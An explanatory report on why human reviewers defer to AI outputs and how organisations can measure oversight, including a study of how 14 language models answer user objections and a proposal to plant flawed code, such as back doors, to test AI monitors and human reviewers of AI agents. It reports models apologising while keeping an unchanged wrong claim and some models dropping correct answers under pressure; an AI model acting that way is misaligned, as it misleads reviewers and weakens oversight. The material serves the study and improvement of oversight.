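Long explanations can make an AI seem more able without making its mistakes easier to find. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in the AI's answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Shortening explanations should therefore remove one reason reviewers feel less intelligent than the AI, with little effect on their ability to spot its mistakes.

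Another approach is to explain only part of the AI's reasoning, so that the reviewer has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance in tests with 264 people looking for the shortest route through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. It is less clear how partial explanations compare with full ones. Ghosh and colleagues list them among the measures that work, but *AI Watchdog* says they reduce over-reliance less than full explanations do.

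An AI can also flag information without recommending what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged information about the case, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

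A flag leaves the decision with the reviewer, which makes deferring harder, whatever the reviewer's reason for it. But it could raise the false override rate if people ignore useful flags as readily as harmful ones. Withholding the verdict from fact-checkers, as described earlier, had a similar drawback.

### When the AI replies to an objection

Many reviewers can now argue with the AI before deciding. Its reply matters most to someone who feels outmatched, because they may have raised their doubt only tentatively. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how 14 language models respond. They had each model answer 210 questions, then challenged its answers in up to six ways:

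- saying that the answer was false
- questioning the evidence for it
- questioning the model's competence
- saying that the answer contradicted established knowledge
- denying that the model had any right to give advice
- warning that the advice could cause harm

Pairing each question with the challenges that suited it, at three levels of strength, gave 32,340 replies. The models kept their original claim in 65% of them, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. They were polite almost regardless of what they did with the claim. In 85% of replies they praised, agreed with or apologised to the user, and they openly pushed back in only 2%. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the models kept their claim unchanged.

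An apology is therefore poor evidence that a model has corrected itself. A reviewer who reads "you're right, I apologise" may approve the next answer without noticing that it contains the same mistake. The models also apologised more often when challenged forcefully (42% of the time, against 22% for mild challenges), although the forceful challenges contained no better arguments.

The models dropped a claim in anywhere from 0.8% of replies, for GPT-5.2, to 40%, for a small DeepSeek model. On factual questions, a model that gave way easily to suit timid reviewers would mostly be abandoning right answers, because about 96% of the models' first answers to those questions were right.

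An AI that always yields does nothing to correct a reviewer's unjustified objections. In the earlier example, the readier reviewer made 144 unjustified objections and 50 justified ones, which left 806 of 1,000 answers correct. If the AI agrees with every objection, 806 answers are still correct, and the reviewer now thinks all 194 objections were sound. If the AI never yields and the reviewer always accepts its reply, 900 answers are correct, but the catch rate is zero.

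Now suppose the AI yields to 60% of the justified objections and 10% of the unjustified ones. A reviewer who accepts its replies would catch 30 errors and overrule about 14 right answers, for a total of 916. But the AI would then be making the final decision, and the reviewer would catch 20 fewer errors than by holding firm. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false override, the reviewer should ignore the replies.

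The most useful reply would contain something the reviewer could check. Alnasser and colleagues found that only 12% of replies named a source, while 56% offered reasoning alone. On questions that asked for advice, models often referred the user to someone else instead, such as a doctor (57% of replies about health) or a lawyer (49% of those about law). Referral to a doctor doesn't help a reviewer who is one. The study used scripted challenges and no human participants, so it doesn't show how reviewers respond to these replies.

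A model could adjust how much it warns people according to what they know. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, gave models a profile of the user's expertise. With a profile strong in computing, the system stepped in on 1 of 30 computing questions and all 30 medical and legal ones. With a literature specialist's profile, it stepped in on all 30 computing questions. No people took part in the study. Reminding people that they are outside their field could make them check more carefully, but it could equally make them feel more outmatched.

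### What the organisation can change

Changing the AI will do little to help reviewers who accept its answers because they fear blame. An organisation could promise to judge each override by the evidence the reviewer had at the time, and to apply the same standard when someone accepts a wrong answer. Otherwise a reviewer who wrongly overrules the AI takes all the blame, while one who wrongly agrees with it can blame the AI.

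Such fears seem to have some basis, since patients in the radiology experiment penalised radiologists for recommending fewer tests than an AI. None of the experiments above tested whether protection from blame changes what reviewers do. Such protection should raise the catch rate, but it could also raise the false override rate, because reviewers would risk less by making unjustified objections.

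When several people review the same case, they could vote anonymously before discussing it. The evidence for this comes from research on groups of people. In Solomon Asch's experiments, cited by Tsuchiya and Baba, people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer in 37% of trials. Tsuchiya and Baba distinguish between conforming to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing and conforming because the others are probably right. Anonymity removes the social consequences, but it doesn't help a reviewer who defers because they feel less capable.

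Anonymity could also reduce overruling, since freelancers in Almog's study overruled the AI less when the recruiter couldn't see how much they relied on it. Hiding individual decisions should lower the false override rate among people who overrule the AI to look independent. It should also raise the catch rate among people who accept the AI's answers to stay out of trouble, so a manager needs to know which group is larger.

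Airlines have long taught junior crew to challenge their seniors. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Other crew members had mentioned the fuel but hadn't pressed the point. After accidents like this, airlines introduced training called crew resource management. Junior crew practise stating a concern, proposing what to do, and repeating the concern more firmly if the captain doesn't respond. Captains practise asking for objections and acting on them.

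This evidence is also only about people, and it applies imperfectly to AI. A co-pilot looking at a fuel gauge usually trusts what it shows and worries about how the captain will react, but a reviewer who feels outmatched by an AI doubts their own reading of the evidence, which assertiveness training doesn't address. The training seems better suited to a junior doctor who has to tell a consultant that an AI diagnosis the consultant has already accepted looks wrong.

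Crew members learn to raise a concern before they are certain, and a review system could let outmatched reviewers do the same by adding a "please check" option beside "accept" and "reject". A reviewer could then report that a date looks odd without claiming to know better than the AI. A second person would need time to check each report, and a timid reviewer might use the option to avoid deciding anything.

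### Matching the measure to the cause

The table matches each likely cause of deference with the measure that best addresses it. A manager who doesn't know the cause can start by looking at reviewers' first answers, which show whether they miss the AI's errors or notice them and defer anyway.

| Why the reviewer defers | Measure | Effect on the two rates | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
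| Misjudges their own ability | Practice with feedback on accuracy and confidence | Fewer false overrides, no clear change in catch rate | Moderate: a randomised experiment by Ma and colleagues |
| Doesn't know where the AI fails | Practice on its right and wrong answers | Better at telling them apart | Moderate, but only with immediate feedback |
| Makes too little effort | Payment for accuracy, with feedback | Higher catch rate, fewer false overrides | Fairly strong on puzzles, where Shaw and Nave tested the two together |
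| Never forms a view | Recording an answer first | Probably a higher catch rate, though people still give up many right answers | Limited as a remedy, good as a way of detecting deference |
| Accepts answers without thinking | Questions about assumptions, short warnings | Higher catch rate in some tests, false overrides seldom measured | Mixed |
| Doubts the AI but has no support | Second opinion on request | Higher catch rate, no rise in false overrides | Limited: one experiment, with advisers who mostly agreed with the AI |
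| Takes the AI's certainty as proof | Confidence labels, once tested | High confidence lowers both rates, low confidence raises both | Good that misleading labels do harm, weaker that honest ones help |
| Is impressed by long reasoning | Shorter reasoning, or flags without recommendations | Higher catch rate, effect on false overrides unclear | Limited |
| Fears blame or a senior colleague | Protection from blame, anonymous votes, crew-style training | Unknown | From humans only, untested with AI |
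| Really is less able than the AI | Evidence they can check, hidden verdicts or smaller questions | Varies with the task | Mixed, and encouragement alone could make accuracy worse |

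## Testing a review process with planted errors

An organisation that adopts any of these measures still has to find out whether its reviewers catch more mistakes. Its ordinary records show how often reviewers overruled the AI, but not how many wrong answers they accepted, because nobody knows which of the accepted answers were wrong. If the organisation plants errors among the AI's answers, it can count how many of them reviewers accept.

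*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a test of this kind for companies whose AI agents do research and write code. AI monitors already do most of the checking there and pass suspicious cases to people. The company would plant flaws, such as a code change containing a back door, and count the share that neither the monitors nor the people catch. Nobody has yet published a comparable test of the human reviewers. The combined figure could make these reviewers look better than they are. If the monitors flag 95 of 100 flaws and people miss the other 5, only 5% go unnoticed, even though people found none themselves. A company should therefore keep a separate count for the flaws that the monitors missed.

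### The airport precedent

Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for at least two decades. A system called threat image projection adds a recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of some real bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image. Screeners in the European Union who find too few planted items have to take extra training.

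Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. They compared screeners' scores on these images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The scores had some predictive value, since screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the covert items, a smaller share than of the planted images.

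It is harder to tell whether planting threats makes screeners better at their job. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that hadn't. In the paper's own experiments, students searched for letters among similar shapes, and planting extra targets helped them find more of the rare real ones, with hardly any false alarms. But when every planted target was a T, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the Os they were also looking for, and the reverse happened when every planted target was an O. An organisation that plants only wrong dates may teach its reviewers to check dates without making them any better at finding other mistakes.

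Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, had less encouraging results with simulated tumours. They compared having two people read each image with having one person read it and also see many planted cases. In the more realistic of their two experiments, people found a larger share of the tumours with planting but also raised more false alarms, with no clear gain in their ability to tell images with tumours from those without (d′). Planting replaced the second reader, so it may still be useful even though it wasn't clearly better than double reading.

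### Running a test

The planted errors should resemble the AI's own. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs by planting figures from the wrong period, another company's figures and numbers with two digits swapped. The set should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. An organisation can also reuse its AI's past mistakes, preferably including some that customers or auditors found, since the ones its reviewers caught were probably easier to spot.

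A few people should then work through the same cases without seeing the AI's answers. If 90% of them get a case right but only 60% of reviewers overrule the planted error in it, lack of knowledge can't explain most of the misses.

Answers with planted errors need the same format and tone as other answers, and they should appear at irregular intervals. The system must also keep them from reaching a patient or customer. Once the reviewer has decided, the system can reveal the planted error, as in airport screening, and then show the AI's original answer for the reviewer to check properly.

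Planted errors measure only the catch rate. To measure the false override rate, the organisation also needs answers it knows are right, so experts should verify a random sample beforehand and mix in the correct ones. Buser and colleagues couldn't count false alarms because the airport's system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained oversized liquids or unseparated electronics.

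Before each round, reviewers should rate how good they are at the task and how good the AI is. The difference between the two ratings is the confidence gap. These ratings may help explain a low catch rate, but they can't replace it as a measure of how well the review process works. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing an AI agent were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing how the previous round had turned out didn't correct this.

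If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. One reviewer who catches 8 of 10 has the same rate, but the interval is 49% to 94%. Buser and colleagues found that screeners each needed to see about 100 planted images before their scores gave even a rough ranking, and 214 on average before the scores could be used for decisions about individuals, such as retraining. Most organisations will be able to use planted errors to judge a team, but not its individual members.

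An organisation needs about 82 independent judgements of planted errors in each of two groups to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% in one to 60% in the other. That number gives it an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 294 judgements in each group.

Several judgements by one person are not independent, because a careless reviewer tends to miss more of them. The number needed therefore grows by a factor of

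1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of planted errors each reviewer sees and r is the correlation between judgements by the same person. With 10 errors each and r = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 156 judgements, or 16 reviewers.

The organisation should repeat the test with new errors, drawn at random from a large pool so the difficulty stays about the same. Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images.

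### Isolating felt inferiority

A low catch rate doesn't show that reviewers feel less able than the AI. To test whether they do, an organisation can change only the label, as in the teacher grading experiment. It randomly assigns reviewers to two groups and gives both the same answers, with the same planted errors. One group reads that the AI does the task better than most people, and the other reads that it does worse than most.

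Telling reviewers that an AI is better than people also suggests that it makes fewer mistakes, which is a good reason to accept more of its answers. Both groups should therefore read the same accuracy figure, so that only the comparison with people differs. If the figure is 90%, then 10% of the answers in the test should be wrong. The organisation can make both comparisons truthfully by choosing different people for each, since the same AI may be better than most trainees and worse than most specialists.

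Suppose the group that reads the less flattering description catches 80% of the planted errors and overrules 5% of the right answers. The table shows what different results in the other group would suggest.

| Catch rate | False override rate | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.3% | They tell right from wrong equally well (d′ is still 2.5) but want more evidence before they object |
| 60% | 5% | They check less well (d′ falls to 1.9) |
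| 82% | 14.5% | They reject some answers regardless of the evidence, as defensive reviewers would |
| 90% | 5% | They check more carefully |
| 80% | 5% | Feeling less able makes little difference here |

These interpretations hold only if the descriptions changed how reviewers compared themselves with the AI. To check this, reviewers should rate themselves and the AI again after reading their description, and the confidence gap should be wider in the group that read the flattering one. If it isn't, the test can't show how feeling inferior affects reviewers. If the gap does widen but both groups catch only 40% of the errors, the organisation should look for another cause of the missed errors, such as too little time or fear of blame.

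Even a clear result would be imprecise. If one group caught 66 of 82 errors and the other caught 49, the difference would be 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 34, assuming every judgement was independent. Telling the first two rows of the table apart would take many more reviewers because the false override rates are so low.

### How the scores can mislead

People miss rare things more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less ready to report one (by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to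 tell targets from other things did not clearly change. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high.

Some of this caution is reasonable when an AI is rarely wrong. But because of it, a test in which 10% of answers are wrong will probably overstate the share of mistakes reviewers catch when the AI is wrong only 1% of the time. Comparing two labels is more reliable because both groups see errors equally often.

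For routine monitoring, the organisation should plant errors sparingly. Adding 20 planted errors to a batch of 1,000 answers that contains 10 real errors triples the number of errors. With one planted error per 100 answers, ten reviewers who each check 200 answers a week could still provide 50 judgements on planted errors in two and a half weeks.

Feedback can make the problem better or worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because they were repeatedly told there had been nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted targets and recommend doing so, especially when people miss them. Reviewers should therefore learn which planted errors they missed, but not get confirmation every time they accept a correct answer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*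 reports that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback also help people find rare targets, but increase false alarms.

Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and considered 34% of them unrealistic. Some of these showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. In others, the item seemed to pass through a solid object or lay at an odd angle to everything else in the bag.

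Odd angles mattered only a little. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that screeners would have missed 12.8% of the planted items instead of 11.7% if none had been badly aligned. The equivalent in a written report would be a planted sentence in a different style from the rest. An organisation can check for this by asking people to sort planted errors from real ones. If they can, reviewers may be able to as well.

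Reviewers who know about a test may check more carefully than usual. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* weren't expecting a test, but seeing the agent fail seemed to have a similar effect. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that a test during an announced week would mainly show how people work that week. It seems better to tell reviewers that testing goes on all year, but not when.

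Knowing about the tests can also make people less careful. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted threat. They recommend keeping covert tests both for this reason and because planted images measure only how well someone reads an X-ray.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff, so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and disregard, override or reverse its output.

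These requirements don't apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The new dates, also given in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most of the technical standards that would help suppliers show compliance are still in development.

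Knowing about automation bias may not change what reviewers do. When Röttger and colleagues warned some writers about AI's political slant, those writers edited its text no more than the others did. People who have the power to override also don't always use it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court case in which a lawyer's filing cited earlier cases that did not exist. Both the lawyer and the trial court could have rejected the citations, but the court relied on them in an order, which an appeal court later set aside.

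Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation could give its reviewers a reject button and teach them about automation bias, then find that they had overruled nothing all year. That could mean either that the AI made no mistakes or that the reviewers missed them. If the same reviewers accept 45 of 50 planted errors, the second explanation is much more likely.
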